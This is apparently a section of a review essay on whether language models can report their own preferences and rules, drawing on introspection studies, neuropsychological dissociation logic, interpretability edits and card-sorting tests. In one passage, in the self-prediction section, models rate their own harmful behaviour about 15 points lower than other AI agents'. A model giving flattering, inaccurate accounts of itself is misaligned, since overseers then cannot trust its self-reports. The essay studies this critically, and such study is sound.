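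The researchers also tested preferences they had not trained into the models, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose. After practice at reporting, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense could guide both the choice of cereal and the description of it. Practice might have taught the models to express common-sense preferences as numbers. Ruling that out would require checking whether another model with the same practice predicted these weights less well.

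Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, agree that the experiment has strong controls against a model inferring the weights from the prompt, but add that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge. A model might have learned that Macbeth dislikes large flats, then used this to choose for him and to describe him. By the definition used here, that description would still be a report, because the same stored preference produced the choice.

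### When accurate reports appear

Atkinson, Plunkett and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned to make choices that matched the intended preferences, with correlations of about 0.9 between intended and actual weights. Only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. The reports of the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their choices, and the researchers cannot explain why.

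Even the largest model learned to apply its rules before it could describe them accurately. In a separate training run, its choices matched the intended weights at 0.82 after 1,000 steps, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, without any training on reporting.

The difference seems to depend partly on where the model stores the preferences. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and by the later stage of training the preferences had moved five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the model that produce words can use a preference only if it appears early enough. They tested this by restricting the training of a 14-billion-parameter model, which had failed to report accurately, to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate. This is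 good evidence that location matters, because they changed the location directly.

They also tested whether the same parts of a model produced both its choices and its reports. They trained 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and scored how much each part contributed to each task. On a scale where 1 means the parts contributed in the same pattern to both tasks, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. Switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task also reproduced the other task more efficiently in the accurate reporters.

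This suggests that the accurate reports were grounded, but some of the difference could come from longer training. Every accurate model in these pairs was built on the version trained for 3,000 steps, and every inaccurate one on the version trained for 1,000. The scores also overlap, and if they roughly follow a bell curve, about one in six accurate models scored below the average for the inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives true descriptions for unrelated reasons.

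### Predicting everyday behaviour

Outside these experiments, people usually want to know about behaviour that nobody deliberately trained. Blandfort and Pawar (*Strangers to Themselves*, 2026) asked twelve models to predict how they would behave in nine sets of tests. One set measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, and the model predicted this rate for different school subjects. As a control, they asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and the model's actual behaviour.

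| Information in the prompt | Question about itself | Question about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models predicted slightly more accurately when the question was not about them. They also estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not show clearly better self-knowledge than smaller models.

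On two tests of whether AI agents break policies, most of the measurable differences in behaviour were specific to each model, so a model had something particular to know about itself. With the exact questions, the models predicted their own behaviour at 0.11 and 0.22, compared with −0.09 and 0.02 for the general question. This improvement is not good evidence of self-knowledge, because what the other models said about themselves predicted the same behaviour better on the first test and about as well on the second, at 0.24 and 0.21.

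These results are compatible with Plunkett's. In Plunkett's experiments, fine-tuning on thousands of choices gave a model a few simple preferences, and the researchers then asked about exactly those. Ordinary training produces tendencies that vary with the situation and may never affect how the model describes itself. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour, self-prediction improved for that behaviour but did not transfer broadly. The training also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing what they used to do. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) also found that the attributes models named only partly matched the ones that drove their decisions.

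Comparing a model with other models can also provide evidence of self-knowledge. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models learned to predict their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could predict it. But a model could do this by working out its answer internally and then describing it, which would not require knowing how it reached the answer.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested knowledge of a model's internals more directly by training several models to describe what activates particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 on features it had not seen in training, compared with 70 for Qwen3 8B. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model in the same family, scored 77. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64, or 74 when the researchers first aligned its internal activity with that of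 Llama 3.1 8B. The advantage therefore seems to come from similar internals, which a closely related model can share.

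## Whether the dissociations show separate pathways for knowledge and control

Some language models state a rule and then break it, and others follow a rule they cannot state. Zhang takes the first kind of mismatch to show that a model has separate pathways for knowing about a procedure and carrying it out. Neuropsychologists have argued since the 1950s about when a pattern of successes and failures justifies such a conclusion. Researchers who study language models can also change a chosen part of a model's internal activity, see what happens, and undo the change, which is hardly possible with patients.

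### From one dissociation to two systems

The argument starts from a *dissociation*, in which a person or model passes one test and fails another that seems to need the same knowledge. It runs as follows:

1. A model passes a test of stating a rule and fails a test of applying it.
2. The two tests are equally hard.
3. Applying the rule must therefore require something that stating it does not, and this is what has failed.
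4. What has failed is a system for controlling behaviour, while the model's knowledge of the rule is intact in a separate system.

Step 2 is a problem for most of the mismatches in the earlier sections. Shallice (2011), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, a summary of his 1988 book, warns that differences in resources can mislead anyone who reasons this way. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), quotes an example from the book, a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so patients lose them first when damage weakens a single reading system. The patient's difficulty therefore doesn't show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words.

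Step 4 can fail even if the tests are equally hard. In the experiment with recorded sounds, Gemini often stated the right rule but failed to get the right information from the recording. Applying a rule may also require copying, counting or keeping one's place. A failure in any of these leaves knowledge of the rule intact, but it isn't evidence of a separate system for control.

### Why opposite dissociations are stronger evidence

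Teuber introduced the *double dissociation* in 1955 to deal with the problem of difficulty. Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, can impair the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. That might only mean that sight is more vulnerable to damage. Finding that damage somewhere else impairs touch but spares sight would rule out this explanation.

Davies describes how such evidence changed a theory of memory. One patient, H.M., could repeat six digits but could not form new long-term memories. Another, K.F., could recall only the first of two digits but learned new pairs of words normally. According to the leading theory, information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. This could explain H.M.'s results but not K.F.'s, so psychologists moved towards theories with a second route into long-term memory.

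Shallice found a loophole, however. Suppose that stating and applying a rule depend on the same system. Stating survives mild damage and then collapses, while applying declines steadily. Two patients might then have these invented scores:

| | Stating | Applying |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, mild damage | 90% | 60% |
| Patient B, severe damage | 10% | 30% |

Patient A is better at stating rules than applying them, and patient B is better at applying them than stating them. This apparent double dissociation could reflect a single shared resource, because A beats B on both tests, as we would expect if B had less of that resource. To exclude that explanation, A must beat B at stating and B must beat A at applying. A single resource cannot produce this cross-over if having more of it never makes anyone worse.

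Dunn and Kirsner (1988) argued in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single process can produce a double dissociation as well as a single one if it helps with one task and hinders the other. Qwen's scores crossed over completely. Its greater readiness to call tools when it reasoned first is probably an example of such a process, since it would help on tasks that needed tools and hurt on tasks that did not.

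Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter pattern, *reversed association*, which requires at least three conditions. Between some conditions both test scores rise, and between others one rises while the other falls. A single process cannot produce this pattern if each score either always rises or always falls as that process increases. Kadlec and van Rooij agree that the pattern is enough to infer at least two processes. Stricter standards matter because much of the support for two kinds of human reasoning disappears under realistic assumptions, as Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019) report in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*.

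Even then, the two processes need not be knowledge and control. Stating and applying might both use the same two components but depend on them to different degrees, so that partial damage to each component produces opposite patterns. There may also be no distinct components at all. If one person has a blind patch 9 degrees from the centre of vision and another has one at 15 degrees, they show a perfect double dissociation within one continuous visual field. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports the effects of systematically damaging a simple electrical system and concludes that double dissociations in a modular system will typically not reveal what the modules are.

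Davies accepts all this and still defends the method. A double dissociation can be evidence for one theory over its rivals, as the case of K.F.'s memory was, though it proves nothing by itself.

### Failures in different models

Two results from the earlier sections look like a double dissociation. In Qiu and colleagues' study, GPT-4 wrote rules for a made-up language that worked when a program applied them, but GPT-4 itself almost never applied them successfully. In Sherburn and colleagues' study, the fine-tuned GPT-3 labelled every string correctly by whether it contained a certain word, but never managed to write that rule down.

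These cases do not form a double dissociation, which requires both systems to take the same two tests. GPT-4 had to apply rules nested within rules, while GPT-3 had to look for a word. When both models took the ArticulateRules tests before any fine-tuning, GPT-4 did better at both labelling and describing the rule, so there was no cross-over.

The comparison also can't rely on two assumptions that neuropsychologists make about patients. The first is that healthy people all have the same basic mental components, so patients with different impairments have different damage to the same system. GPT-3 and GPT-4 differ in size and training, and may have organised the same abilities differently. The second is that damage removes components without adding any. Fine-tuning can add them, and Sherburn and colleagues suspected that it had given GPT-3 a new classifier.

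The puzzles that Beger and colleagues used come closer, because every model had to state a rule and produce a grid for the same 480 puzzles. These three results form a reversed association:

| | Stated the intended rule | Right grid |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 69 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, numbers | 221 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, numbers | 276 | 264 |

Both scores rise from the first row to the second. From the second row to the third, the number of correct rules rises but the number of correct grids falls. The fall is only 26 grids, though, and about 20 more of Claude's grids were right apart from their formatting. If the fall is real, it shows that more than one process is involved, but that is to be expected because one of the tests also requires a model to copy a grid in a set format.

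### The split-brain claim

Zhang claims much more than these comparisons support. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, he or she calls the mismatch "computational split-brain syndrome" and gives a three-part argument that it results from how language models work, and that larger models of the same kind will therefore have it too.

The first concerns *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter a model. Zhang argues that training makes each embedding a compromise between all the contexts in which the token appears. LLaMA2-7B-chat continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", and "9.9 is a" with words such as "number" and "decimal". This may help explain why models compare the two numbers incorrectly. But a model that treats 9.11 as a date has misread the input, which is not evidence of a separate pathway for control. Later layers also adjust a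 token's representation based on the surrounding text, so a poor embedding need not lead to a poor answer.

The second part is about calculation. A language model's *attention* components combine information from different tokens, and its *feed-forward* components then transform the result. According to Zhang, attention can only average the information it receives, so the feed-forward components must produce the answer. They cannot multiply exactly, so they memorise patterns instead.

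This does not show that models cannot carry out arithmetic rules. A feed-forward component built from straight-line pieces cannot multiply every pair of real numbers exactly, but written numbers use only ten digits, and a network can process them digit by digit. The small networks that Quirke and colleagues trained added and subtracted this way almost perfectly. Zhang also mistakenly says that multiplication lies outside TC0, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, but multiplication of whole numbers belongs to TC0.

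Only the third part bears on separate pathways. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, whether the text explains multiplication or gives the answer to a multiplication problem. Zhang argues that nothing in this process connects the explanation to the calculation, so the model learns them separately.

To test this, Zhang wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems in three ways. One version explained the method ("To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts..."), one was an equation (56 × 76 = 4256), and one was a short story about a worker who makes 56 parts a day for 76 days. Zhang compared the internal activity these texts produced in LLaMA2-7B-chat. The explanations formed one group, while the equations and stories were closer to each other than to the explanations.

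But the model did not calculate anything here. The equations and stories already contained the answers, so Zhang compared how the model represents three kinds of text, not how it explains and executes a procedure. Any model that represents what a text is about should represent instructions and results differently. The same separation would presumably appear for sums that the model gets right, in which case it cannot explain the errors. A more informative test would check whether the representations of explanations and calculations are further apart on problems where a model explains the method correctly and then miscalculates. Even that would be a correlation, because Zhang did not alter the model's activity.

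### Changing a colour but not the conclusion

In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) altered the activity of small models. They gave the models a text that stated an object's colour, along with a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. The model could then either report the colour or say who gets the object.

At each token, a layer of Qwen2.5-3B holds its information as a list of 2,048 numbers. A *subspace* is a small set of directions in which such a list can vary. Steele and colleagues searched for subspaces that controlled particular answers, using a method called distributed alignment search:

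1. Run the model on two texts with different colours.
2. Copy the activity along a few directions from one run into the other.
3. Adjust the directions, but not the model, until the copying reliably changes the answer to the one that fits the other text.

They did this once for the reported colour and once for the person. The table shows how often each edit changed each answer:

| Model and edit | Reported colour changed | Person changed |
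|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on the colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on the person | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B, trained on the colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B, trained on the person | 29% | 100% |

If the colour edit from a text about a red cup were applied to a text about a blue one, Qwen would report that the cup was red but still give it to Anna. The other edit would send the cup to Ben while usually leaving the reported colour blue. This result is much closer to a real double dissociation than the comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-4, because both halves come from the same model and the same task. Falcon3 shows a weaker version of the pattern. A third model, Pythia-2.8b, could not apply the sorting rule, so the test was uninformative for it.

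Another possible explanation is that the edits came too late. Steele and colleagues made them at layer 34 of Qwen's 36 layers, by which point the model may already have computed who gets the cup. In that case, changing the colour would no longer change the person. In Falcon3, they made the edits at layer 13 of 22, and changing the colour changed the person about half the time. With only two models, the difference could have other causes, but repeating the experiment at every layer would show whether the split is there from the start or appears only near the end.

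The search method is also biased towards finding a split. It looks for directions that change one chosen answer, whether or not they also change the other, so it may find a direction that affects only the writing of the colour word. The two subspaces in Qwen were nearly at right angles, which is consistent with this bias. Each figure comes from a single run with one sorting rule, and Steele and colleagues give no rates for random edits in this experiment. In their main experiment, which tested a different choice between colours, random edits produced the intended change 58% of the time.

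Other results in the same paper point to shared machinery. In the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the researchers edited values that a text stated and values that the model had to infer. They scored the edits on a scale from 0 (no better than a random edit) to 1 (as much control as the edit had over the answer it was trained on). Edits trained on stated values scored 0.33 to 0.74 on inferred ones, and edits trained on inferred values scored 0.51 to 0.86 on stated ones. A model might therefore keep one record of the colour and read it differently for different purposes.

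Finally, the models reported a colour and used it, but Steele and colleagues never asked them to state the sorting rule. The experiment separates reporting a fact from drawing a conclusion from it. This distinction is related to the one between stating a rule and applying it, but is not the same.

### Decodable information and causal control

Other studies begin with *decodable information*, which a trained classifier can read from a model's internal activity. The model may never use this information, so decoding it while the model acts badly is not enough to attribute that knowledge to the model. To show *causal control*, researchers have to change the information and see whether the output changes with it.

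Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in the early steps of arithmetic problems and had five versions of small Qwen and Llama models continue from there. A classifier had at least a 98% chance of ranking a problem with an error above one without. But among the problems with errors, it predicted which would end in a wrong answer no better than chance. When the researchers had the models redo the faulty step, the classifier flagged errors far less often, but the final answers did not improve.

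The chance-level prediction is weaker evidence than it looks. The models without extended reasoning solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even with no planted error, which left few problems where adding one could make them fail. Still, Goel and colleagues claim only that the information is decodable, and their results give no reason to think the models used it.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* took the extra step of editing the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b moved through a grid in which it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Classifiers estimated from its internal activity how likely it was to be in each possible situation. A second method worked backwards from its moves to estimate how much it valued each situation. The gap is then:

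belief-action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move taken

Suppose the classifiers assign 80% probability to one cell and 20% to another. Moving right would be worth 2 from the first cell and 0 from the second, for an expected value of 1.6. Moving up would be worth 1 from either. If the model moves up, the gap is 0.6. This gap is an amount of lost value, unlike the knowing-doing gap, which is a share of cases.

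The average gap fell from 0.467 before the model had written any reasoning to 0.268 afterward. Classifiers also became worse at decoding the model's location, with exact accuracy falling from 34.8% to 13.1% in situations they had not seen in training. The paper concludes that reasoning made actions more consistent with the available information without making that information more precise.

The drop in the gap is hard to interpret because the estimated values predicted the model's moves poorly. Out of four possible moves, they predicted the correct one 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after it. Much of the gap before reasoning may therefore reflect bad estimates of what the model valued. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two stages, so 0.467 and 0.268 may not be on quite the same scale.

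Editing the model's activity gave little control over its moves. Pushing the activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same as pushing in a random direction. Replacing all the activity over the last twelve tokens of reasoning with activity from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. Changing the text was far more effective. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched every time if the probability of its eventual move was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if it was at least 95%.

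These results don't show that the model ignored what it knew about the grid. The researchers chose to edit where a classifier could detect how *decided* the model was, and they did not edit its information about the key, the door or its location. The model could also still use the rest of its reasoning, which the edits left in place, whereas a new sentence affects every layer from the beginning. The paper says only that the edits tested did not reliably control the action.

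### How large the medical gap is

The 53-point gap in *Interpretability without actionability* is the difference between a classifier's score for ranking medical messages (98.2%) and the share of hazards that Qwen 2.5 7B detected in its replies (45.1%).

A ranking score of this kind, called an *AUROC*, can be perfect while the detection rate is zero, because the detection rate depends on the threshold above which the model flags a case. If every hazardous case scores 0.4 and every harmless one scores 0.2, the ranking is perfect, but a model with a threshold of 0.5 flags no cases.

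The gap between the classifier and the model's replies shrinks from 53 points to about 30 when both are scored on the same measure. The replies detected 45.1% of hazards and correctly passed 84.4% of harmless cases, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 65%. In terms of accuracy, the classifier was right in 96% of cases and the replies in 70%.

Part of the remaining difference comes from how the researchers scored the replies. They searched for phrases such as "contact your provider", so a reply that said to contact the patient's healthcare provider could count as a missed hazard. With a better list of phrases, the detection rate rose from 45.1% to 72.9%.

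The classifier's score probably also overstates the model's knowledge of hazards. Half of the 400 messages were real and half were written by a physician, and 66% of the physician's messages described hazards, compared with 6% of the real ones. A classifier that could only tell the two sources apart would have an AUROC of about 83%. The classifier also reached 96% at the model's first layer, before most of the processing. It may have relied in large part on wording and style that happened to go with hazards in this collection.

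The researchers edited Qwen's activity by pushing it in the direction of the average difference between hazards it detected and hazards it missed. A strong push corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and spoiled 4 of the 65 correct detections. A weaker push corrected five and spoiled five, which was no better than a random push. Another method, which amplified 20 features associated with hazards, changed no results. The paper suggests that later layers compensated for the change. But it is odd for an edit to have no effect, even by accident, so the change may have been too small to matter.

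A model that still misses hazards under a better scoring method has a real problem. It could be detecting the hazard but failing to act on it, as the paper proposes, or it could be misplacing the threshold between urgent and routine cases.

### One system with competing rules

The main alternative to separate pathways is a single system in which several rules compete. A model that has learned both DREM and AND might represent the DREM rule strongly enough to repeat its definition but too weakly to override AND when the model has to answer quickly. This applies the graded account of children's card sorting to language models. The context, such as a request to show its working or the use of a familiar name, can change which rule the model applies.

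The two accounts make different predictions:

| Test | Separate pathways | One system with competing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Make stating and applying equally hard, with the same tempting wrong answer | A gap remains | The gap mostly disappears |
| Compare rules that a model states confidently with rules it states hesitantly | No particular difference in how well it applies them | It applies the confidently stated rules better |
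| Strengthen the rule with an internal edit | Either stating or applying improves | Both improve |
| Strengthen a rival rule | Applying gets worse, but stating does not | Both get worse when the questions are equally hard |

Claude's errors on the two-step DREM problems seem to support the competition account, since they all matched AND. The added sentences in the grid experiment also fit this account, because they worked less often when the model's preference for its own move was stronger. But neither result rules out separate pathways. AND and DREM could compete within a pathway for execution while a separate pathway for explanation retains the correct definition of DREM. To tell the accounts apart, researchers need to find out whether the competition also affects the model's explanations.

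The accounts also differ less than their names suggest. A model could keep one record of a rule and read it by different routes, as Steele and colleagues propose for colours. How much the routes overlap may then depend on training. When Atkinson and colleagues compared models that reported their preferences accurately with models that did not, the accurate ones used more of the same parts for choosing and reporting. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang's view that the way language models learn always keeps the two separate.

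None of these experiments edited the rule itself. Researchers could do this with the "lizard" rules by giving a model examples that fit "contains the word lizard" and copying in activity from a run whose examples fit "starts with the word lizard". They would then ask for the rule in one conversation and for the label of "green lizard" in another. If a single edit in an early layer changed both the stated rule and the label, the model would be using a shared representation of the rule. If every edit that changed one left the other unchanged, at every layer and for many rules, the case for separate pathways would be much stronger.

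## Language models on card-sorting tests, compared with the patients

Several research groups have given language models the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, on which patients with frontal lobe damage typically keep sorting by the old rule after the rule has changed. The models do far worse than healthy people in some studies and better in others. The results depend largely on whether the model writes out its reasoning before placing each card.

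### Direct answers and written reasoning

*A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports the worst scores, from six open models in the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. The models read descriptions of 102 cards and had to answer each with only an option number. The rule changed after every 10 to 15 cards, whether or not the model had found it. The models placed between 27% and 44% of the cards correctly, compared with the 70% to 80% that the paper cites for people.

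In *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) gave three models 64 cards, as images or as text, and changed the rule after ten correct placements in a row. They prompted the models either to answer directly or to write out their reasoning first. The table shows how many categories (runs of ten) each model completed, averaged over ten attempts at each version. Thirty healthy people averaged 4.7.

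| Model | Direct, images | Direct, text | Reasoning, images | Reasoning, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

The two studies agree on how models perform without reasoning. When GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude answered directly from text, they placed 37% to 39% of the cards correctly, within the range de Langis and colleagues found. With reasoning, the same models placed 84% to 87% correctly. De Langis and colleagues left out reasoning on purpose, because people take the test under time pressure.

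The models might have done well because their training data describe this famous test. Hao and colleagues checked this by disguising the test as a task about alien planetary systems, with orbits, atmospheres and moons in place of form, colour and number, and got much the same results.

### Which errors are perseverative

A model can score low without perseverating. If it picked colour, form or number at random for each card, it would be right about a third of the time, and about half its errors would follow the previous rule. Gemma 2 9B came close to this, with 27% of its answers correct and about half its errors following the previous rule. For Qwen2 7B, about nine in ten errors followed the previous rule. But de Langis and colleagues found that accuracy did not rise as the models saw more cards under the same rule, so there is little sign that Qwen had learned the previous rule while that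 rule was correct.

The direct answers in Hao's study contain clearer cases. The published averages and their spread imply that, with text, 12 of the 30 attempts completed exactly one category and the other 18 completed none. Hao and colleagues count an error as perseverative only if it follows a rule that used to be correct, so all the perseverative errors must come from those 12 attempts. GPT-4o completed a category in three attempts, after an average of 12 cards, and then made about 39 perseverative errors per attempt on the remaining 52 cards. In the standard deck, a sorter who kept using the first rule would also make about 39, because that rule still places a quarter of the cards correctly. By the same calculation, Claude made about 32 of a possible 36 errors per attempt in the five attempts where it completed a category, and Gemini made about 25 of a possible 34 in its four.

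These attempts look much like those of Milner's most impaired patients. But when GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, it made only 7.6 perseverative errors per attempt. Most were unavoidable because the sorter learns of a change only by following the old rule and being told "wrong". Claude's 6.3 perseverative errors over five completed categories are close to the minimum of about five.

Unavoidable errors may also explain a result in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which compared five models with 120 people on a 64-card version of the test. DeepSeek-R1 sorted about as accurately as people, and the other four models sorted more accurately. Those four made more perseverative errors than other errors, whereas people did the reverse. The researchers take this as a sign that the models learn differently from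 people. But even a perfect player makes one perseverative error after each rule change, then has two rules left and tries the wrong one half the time. Accurate sorting therefore produces mostly perseverative errors, and people may have shown the opposite pattern simply because they made more slips.

### Images and a fourth rule

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used a harder version of the test, with the card's background colour as a fourth possible rule. The rule changed after five correct placements in a row. A model's score for each rule is five divided by the number of cards it needed, so one error followed by five correct placements scores 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Rules it never completed score zero. The table gives average scores for some of the ten models and for 11 people, all of whom could see a record of their earlier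 moves.

| | Text, three rules | Text, four rules | Images, three rules | Images, four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| o4-mini | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| GLM 4.5V | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

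All these models wrote out their reasoning, so reasoning is not enough by itself. Several models that did well with text did poorly with images, perhaps partly because they misread the cards. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o named colours and shapes perfectly but almost always counted six cards in a picture of five. Even an occasional misreading matters, because the model can mistake the resulting "wrong" for a change of rule. The newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, completed every rule from images, whereas GPT-4o had completed only about half as many categories as people.

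The weaker models failed in different ways. With text and four rules, GLM 4.5V completed an average of three rules out of eight, at about six cards each, and then placed almost no cards correctly. When feedback had excluded at least one rule, it chose an excluded rule 68% of the time. But once it placed three cards in a row correctly, it made no errors until the rule changed. With images and three rules, o4-mini chose an excluded rule only 9% of the time, but got 32% of its placements wrong after finding the correct rule. GLM's errors resemble perseveration, and o4-mini's resemble set loss. These two kinds of error can also occur separately in patients with frontal lobe damage.

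The perseveration rates from different studies are not comparable. Haznitrama and colleagues count a return to any excluded rule, even one that was never correct. De Langis and colleagues count answers that follow the previous rule. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), which compares a language model's card sorting with that of 375 students, counts repeats of an incorrect category after negative feedback.

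### The missing measurement

None of these studies tested for the mismatch that Teuber described in his patient, who said that each card was wrong as he put it down. Hao and colleagues came close by telling the models to write down their hypotheses about the current rule before placing each card, as did Haznitrama and colleagues, who asked for the models' reasoning and a short summary of it. In one published example, a model wrote that it would now match by colour and then did so, matching two red triangles with a red circle. But neither team checked how often the stated rule was correct or how often the placement broke it.

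One could check their transcripts this way on the cards where the rules disagree, and so measure the knowing-doing gap for card sorting. The gap is probably small for the models that reasoned well, because a model that often stated the right rule and then broke it could not complete five categories in 64 cards.

The direct answers are more interesting because GPT-4o perseverated in them without stating a rule. Asking it for the rule before each card might stop the perseveration, as it might with a patient. To avoid this with a model, researchers could copy the conversation at any point, ask one copy which rule is now correct, and have the other place the next card. If the first copy kept answering "form" while the second kept sorting by colour, GPT-4o would be stating the required rule and applying the old one. If the first copy also answered "colour", GPT-4o would have failed to identify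 the new rule.

### When the working tools change

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) and included an explicit instruction about what to do when a rule stops working. The agents scheduled meetings using three groups of tools that all did the same job. Only one group worked at a time, and calls to the others failed. The working group could change without notice after turns 15, 40 and 65.

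In one condition, the prompt also included instructions to keep using whatever had last worked, to switch to a different group as soon as a tool failed, and not to mix groups in the same turn. The score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group in each period after a possible change. The last two columns of the table cover periods when the working group was the third one, which had never worked in the first 40 turns. They show how often the agent did not try that group at all.

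| Model | Score without instruction | Score with instruction | Missed the working group without instruction | Missed it with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |

The instruction's ban on mixing groups probably accounts for most of GPT-5.5's rise from 0.14 to 0.86, so the rise does not show that the instruction cured perseveration. An agent that calls one working tool and one failing tool on every turn completes every task but sends only half its calls to the right group. It scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 over two periods and 0.125 over three. GPT-5.5 behaved much like this. After turn 40, when the third group began to work, it still completed the task on 87% of turns, but it also called the other groups.

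MiMo's score hardly changed, which looks like goal neglect. But people who showed goal neglect could explain the instruction, and Ye did not ask MiMo to repeat it or to say what it should do after a failure. MiMo also seldom had a habit to overcome, since it had been sending at least 80% of its calls to the working group shortly before the change in only 2 of 16 runs. Ye concludes that MiMo had trouble settling on a group rather than leaving one.

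Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is a better candidate. Without the instruction, it settled on the working group in 10 of 16 runs. In those runs, it then missed the new group on 71% of turns, and 93% of those misses were returns to the old group, which is perseveration in the strict sense. The instruction did little to reduce the misses. Again, we don't know whether Gemini could have said what the instruction required. Ye also ran the version with the instruction only eight times per model.

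An agent may also misinterpret the failure. In one published log, MiMo, given no special instruction, tried tool after tool from the two groups it had already used, but none from the third. It noted that each had returned "false", concluded that no morning slot was free, and drafted an email about the lack of availability. An agent that made this mistake would have no reason to change groups. When Ye replaced the bare failure with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek adapted no better, but the other two models were not tested with that message. An agent could also treat switching to another tool in the same group as following the instruction.

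### Patients and models point by point

| | Frontal patients | Models sorting cards | Agents choosing tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of the rule** | Feedback | Feedback, usually with a list of possible rules | Feedback, plus an instruction to switch after failure in one condition |
| **Earlier habit** | Usually ten correct placements in a row | Clear in 12 of Hao's 30 direct-answer attempts with text | Common in DeepSeek and Gemini, rare in MiMo |
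| **Error feedback** | Spoken, so the patient has to remember it | Written, and usually still in the prompt later | Written and still in the prompt, but ambiguous |
| **Recognising one's own error** | Present in some patients, absent in others | Not measured | Visible in some logs, but not measured |
| **Stability** | Can last for decades | Changes with the prompt | Often stable within a run, but can differ between runs |
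| **Damage** | Injury, disease or surgery | None | None |

A model given the possible rules at the start is in the same position as Stuss's patients after the examiner had listed colour, form and number. Leaving out a small detail of this information can greatly lower a model's score. Hao and colleagues normally told the models that the rule would never combine two features. When they removed that sentence, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 4.8 categories to 2.6, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 5.0 to 4.7.

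A patient may perseverate because they have forgotten what the examiner said two cards ago. Forgetting is a less likely explanation for models given a written record, such as GPT-4o, which still had every earlier "wrong" in its context. Seeing the record also helped people modestly, raising the average score of Haznitrama and colleagues' human participants from 0.78 to 0.84.

The patients differ most from the models in having brain damage and in how long their perseveration lasts. Milner's patient K.M. still perseverated 24 years after his operation. GPT-4o stopped as soon as it was prompted to reason, even though the prompt gave no information about when the rule would change. Frontal patients also did better with help, but in Stuss's study, announcing each rule change made the clearest difference.

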